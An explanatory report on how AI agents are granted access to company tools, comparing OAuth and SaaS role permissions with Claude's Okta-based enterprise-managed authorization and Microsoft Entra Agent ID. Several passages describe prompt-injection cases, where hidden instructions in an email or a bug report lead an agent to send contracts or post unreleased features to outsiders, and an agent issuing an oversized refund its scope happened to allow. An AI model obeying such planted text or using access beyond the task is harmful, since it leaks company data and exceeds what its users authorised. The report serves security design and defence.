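# How AI agents are granted access to tools and data, and how this compares with software-as-a-service permissions

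## How SaaS permissions work and what they assume

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools, step by step, to reach a goal someone has set. A tool might search a mailbox, query a customer database or issue a refund. In a company, many of these tools connect to software as a service (SaaS), which means applications that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet, such as email, customer records or project tracking. Someone has to give an agent access before it can use these applications.

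Staff sign in to company software through a central system, administrators assign roles, and programs connect to one another with tokens and keys. Most companies now use these same methods, which long predate agents, to give agents access, often with little adaptation. Postman, which makes software for building APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of requests that a service accepts from other programs), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about this in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026), a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. Three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents at all.

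Whether SaaS permissions suit agents depends on the kinds of user they were designed for. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes two kinds, a person who works through a screen during a session and a backend service that follows a fixed workflow. Auth0 sells identity software, including products for the problem it describes, but its account of these users is fair, and an agent fits neither type.

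### How a company controls who can use what

An employee usually signs in through an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, which checks who staff are and records their groups and roles. The SaaS application accepts the provider's signed statement of who the employee is and which group they belong to, such as finance, instead of checking a password itself. An administrator has already linked that group to a role, which is a named set of permissions in the application. The accountant role in an invoicing application might allow its holder to create and view invoices but not to change bank details. If the employee moves to another team, the administrator changes their group, and their roles change as a result.

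SaaS permissions are based on the principle of least privilege, which means that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. Roles follow this principle only loosely, because many people share each role and staff tend to keep old access when they change jobs. To correct for this, companies hold access reviews, perhaps every quarter or year, in which managers receive a list of who can use what and remove access that is no longer needed. When someone leaves, an administrator also disables their account at the identity provider, so that person can no longer sign in to any application that relies on that provider.

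Programs also need access, which tends to be managed less consistently than access for people. A service account belongs to an application instead of a person. In Google's version, the program signs a request with a private key and receives a token, and no user has to consent. An API key is simpler, a long string that the program sends with each request. Both can keep working after the employee who created them has left, unless someone removes them. SpyCloud, a threat protection firm, surveyed 750 security staff about these non-human identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* reports that 95% of organisations thought they had adequate visibility of them, but only 36% monitored them. SpyCloud also found that companies frequently fail to retire these identities or replace their credentials.

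### One OAuth grant, step by step

Much of the traffic between SaaS applications relies on OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Before OAuth, a program that needed a user's data asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program had to store the password, and it could reach far more than it needed, with no time limit. The user could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others as well. With OAuth, the program gets its own credential. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without ever seeing the password.

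For example, a scheduling program that finds free slots for meetings needs access to an employee's Google calendar. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes the steps for granting that access.

The developer has already registered the scheduling program with Google and received an identifier for it. The process starts when the employee clicks "connect". The program opens a browser at Google's authorization server, which issues tokens, and sends a request containing the identifier and one or more scopes. A scope names a kind of access. Google's calendar scopes range from viewing events to permanently deleting every calendar the user can reach, and Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do. The scheduling program needs a read-only scope. It also generates a random string, keeps it, and sends a hash of it with the request. Nobody can practically work out the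 original string from the hash.

Google then signs the employee in and asks for consent in a window that shows the program's name and a summary of the access it wants. The employee can normally agree to all of it, some of it or none. A Google Workspace administrator can block certain scopes, in which case the request fails whatever the employee clicks. If the administrator has marked the program as trusted, the program receives either all the scopes it requested or none. Microsoft says an administrator on its platform can also consent once on behalf of the whole organisation.

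If the employee agrees, Google sends the program a code through the browser. The program returns the code with the random string, and Google checks the string against the earlier hash, so an intercepted code is useless by itself. Google then gives the program two tokens. The program presents the access token with each request. In Google's sample response, this token lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour, and its type is "Bearer", meaning whoever holds it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. The refresh token lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens.

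The program asks the calendar service for next week's events and attaches the access token to the request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers this kind of request, then returns the events. The program can reuse the token for similar calendar operations, but can't use it to access the employee's contacts.

The access token expires after about an hour. The program then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, without the employee having to be present. This can continue for months or years. Some Google products let users set an end date when they consent, but most grants last until the refresh token expires or the user withdraws consent.

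The last step is withdrawing access. The employee can remove the program in the account settings, or the program can ask the server to cancel its tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that some access tokens can keep working after the user has revoked the refresh token behind them. These tokens carry all the information a service needs to accept them, so the service never checks with the authorization server. Giving them short lifetimes limits the damage.

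Google's scope for reading calendars covers any calendar the employee can open, including those shared by colleagues, and last year's events as well as next week's. Nothing in the grant refers to scheduling. The program reads only next week's events because its developer wrote it that way.

Token exchange also comes up often with agents. A service that receives a request may need to call a second service to answer it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how the first service can send the token it received to the authorization server and get a different one back, often with narrower permissions. In the paper's example, the new token works at a single backend and lasts one minute. The new token can identify both the user and the program acting for the user, which the paper calls delegation. It can also identify only the user, which the paper calls impersonation,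 and the backend then cannot tell the program from the user. The exchange does not normally cancel the original token, and cancelling the original cancels the new one only if whoever builds the system links them.

### The same grant, given to an agent

Suppose the employee replaces the scheduling program with an agent and grants it access to the calendar and the files, and the right to read and send mail. The consent window, the tokens and the refreshing work as before. (Many AI products connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that can also use OAuth.) The employee then types, "Set up a meeting with the supplier next week and send them whatever they need beforehand."

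Anyone with the scheduling program's code could list in advance the few calls it makes. No such list exists for the agent, because the model may look at the calendar, search the mailbox for the supplier's address, open a few files with promising names and send one of them. On another run it may choose a different file, or read through a year of correspondence first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, draws this distinction between conventional systems, whose calls are fixed in code, and agents, which decide what to do as they run, from text that mixes instructions with outside information.

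Two ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and sending them discloses them to another party. The user gets a report either way, so a finished task is poor evidence that the agent did only what the user meant to allow. The plan is also incomplete when the user consents, because the agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after looking at something else.

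A second difficulty is that the text an agent reads can contain instructions meant for the agent. A message in the mailbox might tell it to forward the latest contract to an outside address, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the agent reads the contract under its file scope and sends it under its mail scope, and both services receive valid requests. The agent is then a confused deputy, an older term for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The scheduling program also read text from outside, in the titles of calendar events, but an ordinary program of that kind treats a title as text to display.

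Broad permissions can lead to harm even without an attacker. Auth0 describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The billing service offers a single scope for making changes, so the agent can also issue refunds of any size, change a customer's payment method or cancel a subscription. When someone asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent issues it, and the scope allows this just as it would allow a $20 refund.

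Both its scope and its code limit what a conventional program does. When a model's choices replace the code, only the scope remains as a limit, and it is as broad as before. Using OAuth more carefully seems to solve part of this problem. Google already recommends that a program request a scope when it needs it, for instance when the user presses an "Add to Calendar" button. Auth0 accepts that scopes, session tokens and service accounts can work well for agents, given strict limits and checks while the agent runs. But the button works because the user is present and pressing it makes the purpose clear. An agent partway through a long task at night may have no user present and no similar action to show why it needs access.

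### Whose access the agent uses

In what Microsoft calls delegated access, a program such as an AI agent acts for a signed-in user and can reach no more than that user can. In application access, the program acts under its own identity, with permissions that an administrator has granted to it directly. For example, Microsoft's Files.Read.All permission lets a program read the files that the user can open if it is granted as a delegated permission, but every file in the organisation if it is granted as an application permission. Users can consent to many delegated permissions themselves, whereas application permissions generally need an administrator's consent.

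Delegated access is the safer of the two when the permissions are as broad as that one, but it can extend to everything the user can reach. In a survey by Delinea, an identity security vendor, IT leaders reported relying on the user's existing permissions to limit what an agent could do. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) notes that these may include privileges that an employee accumulated over years and that are unrelated to the agent's assignment. An agent with its own identity and a single role on a single storage account could easily have less access than an agent acting for a finance director.

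In practice, agents get their credentials in four ways. One is an OAuth grant from an employee. The service treats the agent's program as a separate client acting for that employee, who can withdraw the grant without affecting anything else. Another is for an administrator to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft now offers identities made for agents, to which administrators assign roles as they would to any other program, and the log then records which agent took each action.

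The other two ways are mostly shortcuts. An agent may use a service account that several programs already share. This takes minutes to arrange, but the account holds the combined permissions of all of them, and an administrator who disables it to stop the agent stops the other programs too. An agent may also use a person's access directly, for example by running in an engineer's session with the engineer's cloud role, or by using an API token that the engineer saved in a file. Unlike with an OAuth grant, nobody has consented to the agent's access specifically. The service treats the agent's requests as the engineer's, and there is no separate permission to withdraw.

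In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked with Aembit, another identity vendor, to survey 228 IT and security professionals. The results suggest how common each arrangement is. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 52% of organisations used an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of running software) for agents, 43% used a shared or generic service account, 36% used a dedicated identity, and 31% let agents operate as a human user. The figures add up to well over 100% because many organisations do several of these at once. They also don't match the four ways exactly, since the survey had no separate category for OAuth grants. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), only 18% of respondents said that they base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, and 68% of organisations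 could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

Other estimates of the share of agents with their own identity vary. Postman's is about a third, while *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites 21.9%, with another 45.6% running agents on shared API keys. Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell, and the questions differed, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but all of them put dedicated identities in the minority. Inexperience does not seem to be the whole explanation. In Postman's survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better organised in nearly every respect, yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. The higher figure is probably because the companies that design APIs first also run many more agents.

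Agents tend to keep their access, however they get it. These standing permissions stay in force between tasks until they expire or someone removes them. Delinea found that 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on the data that AI tools could reach, but 42% had no automatic way to remove access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, some wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. In Postman's survey, 9% of respondents had a process for retiring an agent.

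### Six assumptions

SaaS permissions work for staff and conventional programs because they rely on assumptions that are mostly true of them. Six of these assumptions matter for agents. None held perfectly for SaaS, but companies managed partly because when one assumption failed, another could limit the harm. For example, a scope that was much too broad did little harm while the code using it made the same three calls every day.

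1. A company can know in advance what access a person or program needs. This was reasonable because a developer can list the calls a program will make, and Microsoft still requires application permissions to come from a fixed list in the program's registration. It was already weak where a service offered only coarse scopes, so that a program which issued refunds also had to hold the right to cancel subscriptions.

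2. Fixed code makes a program's use of its access predictable. A company could test a program once and expect the same behaviour the following month. But suppliers update their programs after the customer has consented, often under the same scopes and so without asking again, and a thief who has copied a bearer token is not running the supplier's code at all.

3. Human judgement keeps people from using all the access they hold. Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security firm Sequretek, makes the point in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*: an employee may have permission to do something and still recognise that it falls outside the job. That let companies tolerate roles that were somewhat too generous. It failed whenever an employee was careless or dishonest, or when someone else had taken over the account.

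4. A company can review each connection alone. If one program reads the calendar and another backs up the files, approving the first changes little about the second. Automation services that copy data between applications had already strained this, since permission to read in one place and permission to send from another together make permission to export.

5. Authority passes once, from a user to one program. Otsuka and colleagues observe that OAuth presumes a person who consents there and then, and a single step from one program to one service, which describes the scheduling program well. It was a poor description of any service that called further services behind the scenes, and token exchange, which deals with that case, leaves the old and new tokens only loosely connected.

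6. Needs change slowly enough for periodic review. Employees change jobs every few years and many integrations run unaltered for longer than that, so a quarterly or yearly check would catch most of what had gone stale. It did not catch everything: Lodderstedt and colleagues were already writing about the abuse of abandoned tokens in 2013, when the program that had left one behind was usually something a user had installed and forgotten.

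## Connections that IT sets up once for everyone: enterprise-managed authorization in Claude and Okta

Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can work as an agent in a company's other software through connectors. Each connector links Claude to one outside service, such as Slack or Jira, usually using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Until June 2026, every employee who wanted to use a connector had to approve it personally. That month, Anthropic and the identity provider Okta introduced enterprise-managed authorization, in which an administrator approves a connector once and everyone in the chosen groups gets it. Companies then manage the agent's connections with the same groups, sign-in and offboarding procedures they already use for SaaS.

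### One approval per person per connector

In its course for administrators, Anthropic describes three steps required before an employee can use a connector. An owner of the company's Claude account adds the connector, and an owner decides which roles get it. The employee then has to connect their own account at the service, and by default nobody can do that for them.

The employee connects the account through an OAuth grant, much like the one for the calendar program. Claude sends a request to the connector's MCP server, the program through which a service offers its tools to AI applications. The server rejects the request and returns the information Claude needs to find its authorization server. The employee signs in there and approves the connection, and Claude receives an access token for delegated access to the employee's account.

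In a firm with 500 staff and 12 connectors, this comes to 6,000 approvals. At a minute each they would take 100 hours, which is tolerable when 500 people share the work. Upkeep is more of a problem, because each new employee must make 12 approvals, each new connector needs another 500, and when someone leaves, an administrator must find and withdraw 12 separate grants.

In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reports that users see repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest difficulties in running MCP at a company. According to the MCP announcement, security teams could not enforce a consistent policy, because access depended on what each employee had authorized, or stop someone from connecting a personal account to a work tool.

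### What the current MCP specification requires

The latest revision of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules cover servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that communicates directly with a client on the same machine should take its credentials from that machine's settings instead.

Where the rules apply, each access token should work at only one MCP server. The client has to name the server it wants to reach, both when it asks for approval and when it collects the token, and the server has to reject tokens meant for any other. Without these rules, a hostile server could take the token an employee had approved for it and use it elsewhere, posing as Claude. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it receives.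 A server that needs data from a second service has to get a separate token from that service's authorization server. The same document recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them.

The specification's treatment of scopes suits agents better than a single consent screen that covers everything. A server should specify which scopes the current request needs. If Claude has permission to read files and then tries to save one, the server can refuse and identify the missing scope, and Claude then asks the user for it. This resembles Google's advice to request a scope when it is needed. However, when the client asks again, it should also include every scope it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that needed write access once will therefore tend to keep it, and the procedure has no step for removing it when the task ends.

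Binding each token to one server also doesn't stop the agent from carrying data between servers. For example, Claude can read customer records with one valid token and post them to Slack with another. The fourth assumption, that a company can review each connection separately, is therefore as weak here as before.

### From sign-in to tool call

Enterprise-managed authorization replaces the employee's approval with a decision by the identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) describe the underlying pattern, called Cross App Access, in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Parecki works for Okta. The draft defines a signed statement, called an ID-JAG, in which the identity provider confirms that a particular program may act for a particular employee at a particular service.

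Suppose an employee wants Claude to summarise this week's open bugs in Linear, an application for tracking software work.

1. The employee signs in to Claude through Okta. Okta checks who they are and gives Claude an ID token, which is a signed record of the sign-in. Claude also gets a long-lived refresh token from Okta.
2. Claude asks Okta for an ID-JAG addressed to Linear's authorization server.
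3. Okta checks its policy. The administrator must have approved the connector, and the employee must be in a suitable group or role and meet any other conditions, such as rules about how they signed in. If the answer is no, Claude never gets a token for Linear.
4. Claude presents the ID-JAG to Linear's authorization server, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the employee it names and whether Linear is the intended recipient. It also checks that this customer really uses the identity provider that signed the statement. It then sends Claude an access token, without opening a browser or asking the employee anything.
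5. Claude calls the Linear tool with the access token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, and Linear applies the employee's own permissions.

Parecki and colleagues leave the final decision to the service's authorization server, which determines whether to honour an ID-JAG from the identity provider and which scopes to grant. Atlassian, which makes Jira, describes a similar arrangement in its version, where the identity provider decides whether the connection may exist, but Atlassian still issues its own access tokens with their own scopes.

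Control over how long the credentials last is also divided. In its instructions for connector developers, Anthropic says it does not control the lifetime of the ID-JAG or the access token.

| Credential | Issuer | Who checks it | Who sets its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID token | Identity provider | Claude at sign-in, then the identity provider when Claude asks for an ID-JAG | Identity provider |
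| Identity provider's refresh token | Identity provider | Identity provider | Identity provider; Anthropic says customers' administrators will be able to set this in future |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider | Connector's authorization server | Identity provider |
| Access token | Connector's authorization server | Connector's MCP server | Connector's authorization server |

When an access token expires, Claude uses the refresh token to get a new ID-JAG and exchanges that for a new access token. The employee sees none of this, and the connection lasts as long as the refresh token does.

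Anthropic's instructions are looser than the core specification in telling developers to accept requests that don't name the MCP server Claude is connecting to. Anthropic allows this because some identity providers can't pass the name along. The ID-JAG would still show that it was meant for Linear. But a supplier with several MCP servers behind one authorization server would need another way to limit each token to a single MCP server.

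### The rollout

The MCP extension became stable on 18 June 2026, and Anthropic opened its beta the same day. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* lists Okta as the only identity provider at launch and seven connectors: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. In the launch post, Cameron Leavenworth, an IT engineer at the finance software company Ramp, says that Ramp connected 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. If every employee had been due all seven connectors, that would have avoided 14,000 individual approvals. His account is fair evidence that the setup is quick, but it doesn't cover what Claude did with the connections afterwards.

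The feature became generally available on 24 August. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined then, with Exa, Miro and Zoom to follow. WorkOS sells software that handles the connector's side of this exchange. Anthropic's help page hasn't added Datadog, Notion or Slack to its list of ten connectors. Okta is still the only supported identity provider, so a company that signs its staff in through Microsoft Entra ID can't yet use the feature in Claude.

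Adoption has also spread beyond Claude. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has had a preview of the same extension since June. On the day of Claude's general release, Okta (2026) added Cross App Access, under the name Agent SSO, to its standard sign-on product at no extra charge. That product has more than 20,000 customers. According to the Model Context Protocol site, the extension is never active by default. It works only when the identity provider, the AI application and the connector all support it. The ID-JAG specification was also still a draft, in its fourth revision, so details could change.

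### What the identity provider decides

Most of this is ordinary SaaS administration. Okta groups determine who gets a connector, just as they determine who gets an email account. One administrator approves a supplier for everybody, one console shows who has access to what, and disabling a departing employee's Okta account cuts off all their managed connectors along with their other applications. The sixth assumption behind SaaS permissions, that needs change slowly enough for periodic review, causes less trouble here because a group change takes effect at the next token renewal, without anyone having to find an old OAuth grant.

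Enterprise-managed authorization can also replace worse arrangements. Previously, only the owners of an organisation's account with Supabase, a database service, could connect it to Claude. Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, says in Anthropic's launch post that the alternative was to give the whole team personal access tokens. According to Supabase (2026), each employee's connection now covers the projects and permissions that person already has. For most staff, this delegated access is much narrower than an owner's access.

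But Okta decides only which person may use which connector, and perhaps with which scopes. An ID-JAG must specify the employee, the AI application, the service, the issuer and the period of validity. In Parecki and colleagues' example, a wiki application gets an ID-JAG for a chat service. It is valid for 1,000 seconds and has two scopes, for reading chats and chat history, but it doesn't specify a channel or a reason. Okta receives the same ID-JAG request whether the employee asks Claude to summarise the open bugs in Linear or to close them all. Whether Claude can close them depends on the scopes in the access token and the employee's permissions in Linear, both of which an administrator set beforehand.

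An ID-JAG can carry structured details in addition to scopes, and these could in principle limit a token more narrowly, to one project or one document. Somebody would have to work out those details from the employee's request before Claude asked Okta for the ID-JAG. Researchers studying permissions tied to a single task are trying to do this, but neither Anthropic nor Okta offers it in this product. In the set-up guide for the beta, Okta told administrators to register Claude as an agent, add each connector to it and set the scope condition to "Allow all". In the general release, administrators can choose the scopes for each connector on a screen in Claude, and they can narrow these further for individual roles.

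Removing the consent screen also has drawbacks. WorkOS points out that the screen often asked the employee which account and workspace to connect, and with what scopes. The connector now has to infer this from the ID-JAG. The screen also meant that an employee had chosen each connection. According to MCP's announcement, individual approval kept most of the available tools switched off, a problem that central approval is meant to fix. In the firm with 500 staff and 12 connectors, perhaps a third of the 6,000 possible connections would have existed under the old system. If the administrator enables everything for everyone, all 6,000 exist once everyone has logged in, including those that employees will never knowingly use. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a document can then misuse more tools. A careful administrator can avoid much of this by giving each group only the connectors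 it needs, but this is as easy to neglect as the same advice about SaaS roles.

### Controls on individual tools

Administrators on Claude's Enterprise plan can set permissions for each tool in a connector. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* describes three levels. "Always allow" lets employees choose to skip confirmation, "Needs approval" makes them confirm each call, and "Blocked" hides the tool from Claude. In Anthropic's example, an administrator sets the Jira search tool to "Needs approval" for a role and blocks all the other Jira tools. If an employee in that role asks for a new ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool for that.

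Blocking is a strong control because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Anthropic enforces it on its own servers, so if the tool for deleting tickets is blocked and an injected instruction leads the model to call it, the call fails. For the blocked tool, this restores some of the predictability that a conventional program gets from its fixed code.

A role can only tighten the organisation-wide setting for a tool. But if an employee has several roles, the most permissive one applies. Suppose the support role blocks ticket deletion and the project lead role always allows it. An employee with both roles can have Claude delete tickets, unless the organisation-wide setting forbids it. New custom roles start at "Needs approval" for every connector, but roles that existed when Anthropic introduced these controls started at "Always allow". The controls don't cover connectors that employees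 run on their own machines.

In Cowork, the version of Claude that carries out longer office tasks, employees also have to approve tools that can write to a connected service separately for each task, whatever their roles allow. This is the default, and an administrator can change it. It is the closest the system comes to tying permission to a task. But the approval covers any use of the tool during that task, so an employee who lets Claude post to Slack has not approved a particular channel or message.

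Approving each call is more precise because the employee can see what Claude is about to do, but it depends on the employee reading each prompt. Companies wanted enterprise-managed authorization partly because staff were tired of consent prompts, and an agent that makes 40 calls in an afternoon could produce far more prompts than 12 connectors did. Anthropic seems to feel the same pressure, as it is making "Automatically approve" the default mode for Cowork tasks on Team plans, while most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in "Manually approve".

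### How quickly access ends

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that when a company revokes an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect "immediately" across all MCP clients. This is true of new tokens, but a token that Claude already holds can keep working until it expires. A one-hour access token, for example, could still work for up to an hour after the revocation.

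- **10:00.** Linear's authorization server issues Claude an access token for an employee. It expires at 11:00.
- **10:05.** An administrator withdraws the employee's access in Okta. Okta will refuse any further request for an ID-JAG.
- **10:05 to 11:00.** Claude can go on using the token. Linear's MCP server checks the token and doesn't ask Okta about the employee again.
- **11:00.** The token expires. Claude asks Okta for a new ID-JAG, Okta refuses, and the connection ends.

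So access can continue for 55 minutes after the administrator withdraws it. Linear could end it sooner by revoking the token, but it would first have to learn of the change. Anthropic's help page words this more carefully than the MCP documentation, saying that existing sessions end when the access token expires or is revoked. Okta (2026) promises only that access is "quickly revoked".

The gap could be slightly longer, up to the lifetime of the ID-JAG plus that of the access token. Suppose Okta issued an ID-JAG at 10:04 that was valid for 1,000 seconds, as in the draft's example. Claude could exchange it until 10:20:40, and a one-hour access token issued at that moment would last until 11:20:40. Claude would normally exchange the ID-JAG at once, which would make the gap shorter.

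Tokens that expire sooner would reduce this delay. With a ten-minute token, access in the first example would end at 10:10, five minutes after the administrator acted, and employees wouldn't notice the extra renewals. In its launch post, Anthropic presents shortening the lifetime as something administrators can do, but according to its developer instructions, the connector's authorization server sets the lifetime. A customer can therefore shorten it only if the connector's supplier provides a way.

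To cut off access sooner, an administrator on the Enterprise plan can also block the connector for the employee's role in Claude. Anthropic says role changes can take up to 15 minutes, so Claude should stop making calls by 10:20. Blocking the connector doesn't cancel the access token, so anyone who had copied it could still use it until 11:00.

A company can leave individual sign-in switched on alongside managed authorization. If managed authorization fails, Claude then asks the employee to sign in to the connector themselves. Anthropic offers this so that a fault at the identity provider doesn't lock people out. But if Claude also does this when Okta refuses someone on purpose, an employee who has changed teams but still has a Linear account could regain the withdrawn access by signing in themselves. Administrators can prevent this by requiring the connector to work only through the identity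 provider.

This is still better than individual approval, where a forgotten grant can last for months. But an hour matters more with an agent than with a person. Cowork can run tasks on Anthropic's servers while the employee's computer is off, so a task that began at 10:00 might make hundreds of calls before the token expired, unless the company had also shut off the employee's access to Claude.

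### What central approval leaves open

Outside security firms have generally welcomed the extension but described it as incomplete. Evoke Security's *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth* calls it a first step towards more granular control of MCP. Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* argues that it leaves work for a gateway, a program that sits between agents and their connectors. Obot sells a gateway, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

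Okta's August announcement compares Agent SSO with a separate subscription called Okta for AI Agents on three questions: where a company's agents are, what they can connect to, and what they can do. For the third question, it lists Agent SSO as "N/A".

Okta's reply to the criticism is the separate subscription, which finds agents that nobody registered, assigns them human owners and covers connections that Cross App Access doesn't reach, such as those made with service accounts. To govern what agents do, Okta lists periodic certification of their access, approval workflows, "advanced authorization" and a way to shut an agent off. The first two are the access reviews and sign-offs that companies already use for staff. Shutting an agent off helps once somebody has noticed a problem. More detailed authorization could help before that, but Okta doesn't explain in its announcement how it would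 distinguish an action the employee wanted from one they didn't.

Anthropic points to the controls on individual tools. Otherwise, according to its help page, the identity provider's policies and the connected service's permissions govern access decisions and the data each connector can reach. That describes the design accurately, but it means that Okta checks the employee's group, Linear checks the employee's permissions, and no party compares Claude's action with the employee's request.

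Suppose a customer's bug report in Linear contains a hidden instruction to post the list of unreleased features in a Slack channel that outsiders can read. The employee using Claude belongs to the right groups for both connectors and may read the list and post in the channel. Every token is valid and goes to the right server. If the model follows the instruction, the company's remaining protection is the approval prompt for the Slack tool, which helps only if the administrator has left it on and the employee reads it.

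## Giving an agent its own identity and roles: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

When Claude connects to Linear through Okta, it uses the employee's access. This makes sense when one employee asks for something and waits for the answer, but not when an agent works overnight for a whole sales team, because no single person's access fits the team's work. Microsoft built Entra Agent ID for such cases. It gives each agent its own account in the company's directory, to which administrators assign roles and permissions. According to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra*, it became generally available on 1 May 2026.

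### From blueprint to first call

Entra represents an ordinary SaaS program in two parts. The app registration is the developer's definition of the program, including the permissions it will ask for. The enterprise application is the program's account in one customer's tenant, which is that customer's section of Microsoft's directory. Each registration has one account per tenant, and administrators grant permissions to that account.

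Agent ID adds another layer, so one program can have many accounts in the same tenant. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant separately to five sales teams, one of which covers North America. That team's assistant might be set up as follows.

1. A developer creates a blueprint, which is the template for all five assistants. It records their name, their publisher and the permissions they need. It also holds the credentials, such as a certificate.
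2. Entra creates a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint in the company's tenant. Microsoft says a blueprint can do only one thing there, which is to create and remove agent identities.
3. The service that runs the assistants uses the blueprint to create an agent identity for the North American team. It names a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent, such as the team's manager.
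4. If the assistant needs its own mailbox, it also gets a user account, permanently linked to its agent identity.
5. An administrator gives the agent identity a role that lets it read one storage account, where the company keeps its price lists.
6. When the assistant needs a price list, its software presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra and gets a token that names the North American agent identity. It exchanges this for an access token that works at the storage service.
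7. The storage service checks the access token and the agent identity's roles, then returns the price list.

The table compares these parts with their nearest SaaS equivalents.

| In Agent ID | Nearest SaaS equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | App registration | One set of credentials serves many accounts in a tenant |
| Blueprint principal | Enterprise application | Creates agent identities but doesn't do the agents' work |
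| Agent identity | Enterprise application, in its role of holding permissions | Has no credentials of its own |
| Agent's user account | Employee's account | Has no password and belongs to one agent identity |
| Owner | Owner of an app registration | An owner of a blueprint can affect all its agents |
| Sponsor | None | Accountable for the agent, with almost no technical control |

The blueprint holds the credentials, while the agent identities hold most of the permissions. Nobody can add a password to the North American assistant alone, which prevents one way of hijacking it. An administrator can also stop all five assistants at once by disabling the blueprint. But anyone who obtains the blueprint's credentials can act as any of the five.

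Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports a maximum of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Microsoft applies this cap only to other companies' management platforms that create identities without a signed-in user. Its own agent-building products, Foundry and Copilot Studio, are exempt. A blueprint can also come from an outside supplier, which then holds the credentials for the agents in every customer's tenant. SaaS customers already run a similar risk with suppliers' programs, but each program has one account per tenant.

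Compass Security, a security testing firm, ran about 460 tests of who could change what. Blueprint owners could make every change the firm tried on their blueprints, including adding credentials, whereas sponsors could only add more sponsors. A company might therefore reasonably make the sales manager the sponsor, but the owner's account needs the same protection as an administrator's.

Microsoft built these agent objects from its existing types of account, so it also has to keep the powers to manage each type separate. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how a role meant for managing agents could also take control of ordinary programs' accounts. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed this by 9 April, about three weeks before general release. Compass later found that two existing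 roles for managing applications had no control over agent objects.

### Three ways to sign in

The sales assistant can get access in three ways, depending on the work.

If a salesperson asks an agent to find a free hour next week, the agent can act on that person's behalf. This is delegated access, and the access token lists the salesperson as the user and the agent identity as the program acting for them.

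If an agent prepares a forecast overnight, it can act under its own authority, and the token then names only the agent identity. This is application access, but each team's assistant has its own account instead of sharing one for the whole program.

The assistant can also sign in through its user account, because some services accept only users. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains that such an account can have a mailbox and file storage, appear in the organisation chart and belong to groups. Colleagues can mention the assistant in Teams or in a document. The company has to buy a licence for these services, as it would for an employee.

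An agent's own user account also accumulates access, as an employee's does. Microsoft describes access on behalf of a user as lasting for the request, but access through the agent's own user account as "persistent, accumulative". If salespeople share a folder with the assistant for one bid and add it to a channel for another, it may still have access to both a year later. When employees change jobs or leave, somebody has a reason to check their access, but an agent may do the same job for years without prompting a check.

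Separate identities should make it easier to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, which most companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not do. But Microsoft says in its FAQ that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other accounts by default. The logs list agent identities alongside ordinary programs, and agents' user accounts alongside people, so an investigator has to look up the recorded identifier to tell which are agents. When an agent uses an engineer's own session, the logs don't contain that information.

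### Permissions inherited from the blueprint

Without inheritance, an administrator would have to grant the same permissions to each of the five sales assistants. Microsoft lets an agent identity inherit a permission from its blueprint only if the blueprint marks the relevant service's permissions as inheritable and someone with the authority to consent has granted that permission to the blueprint principal.

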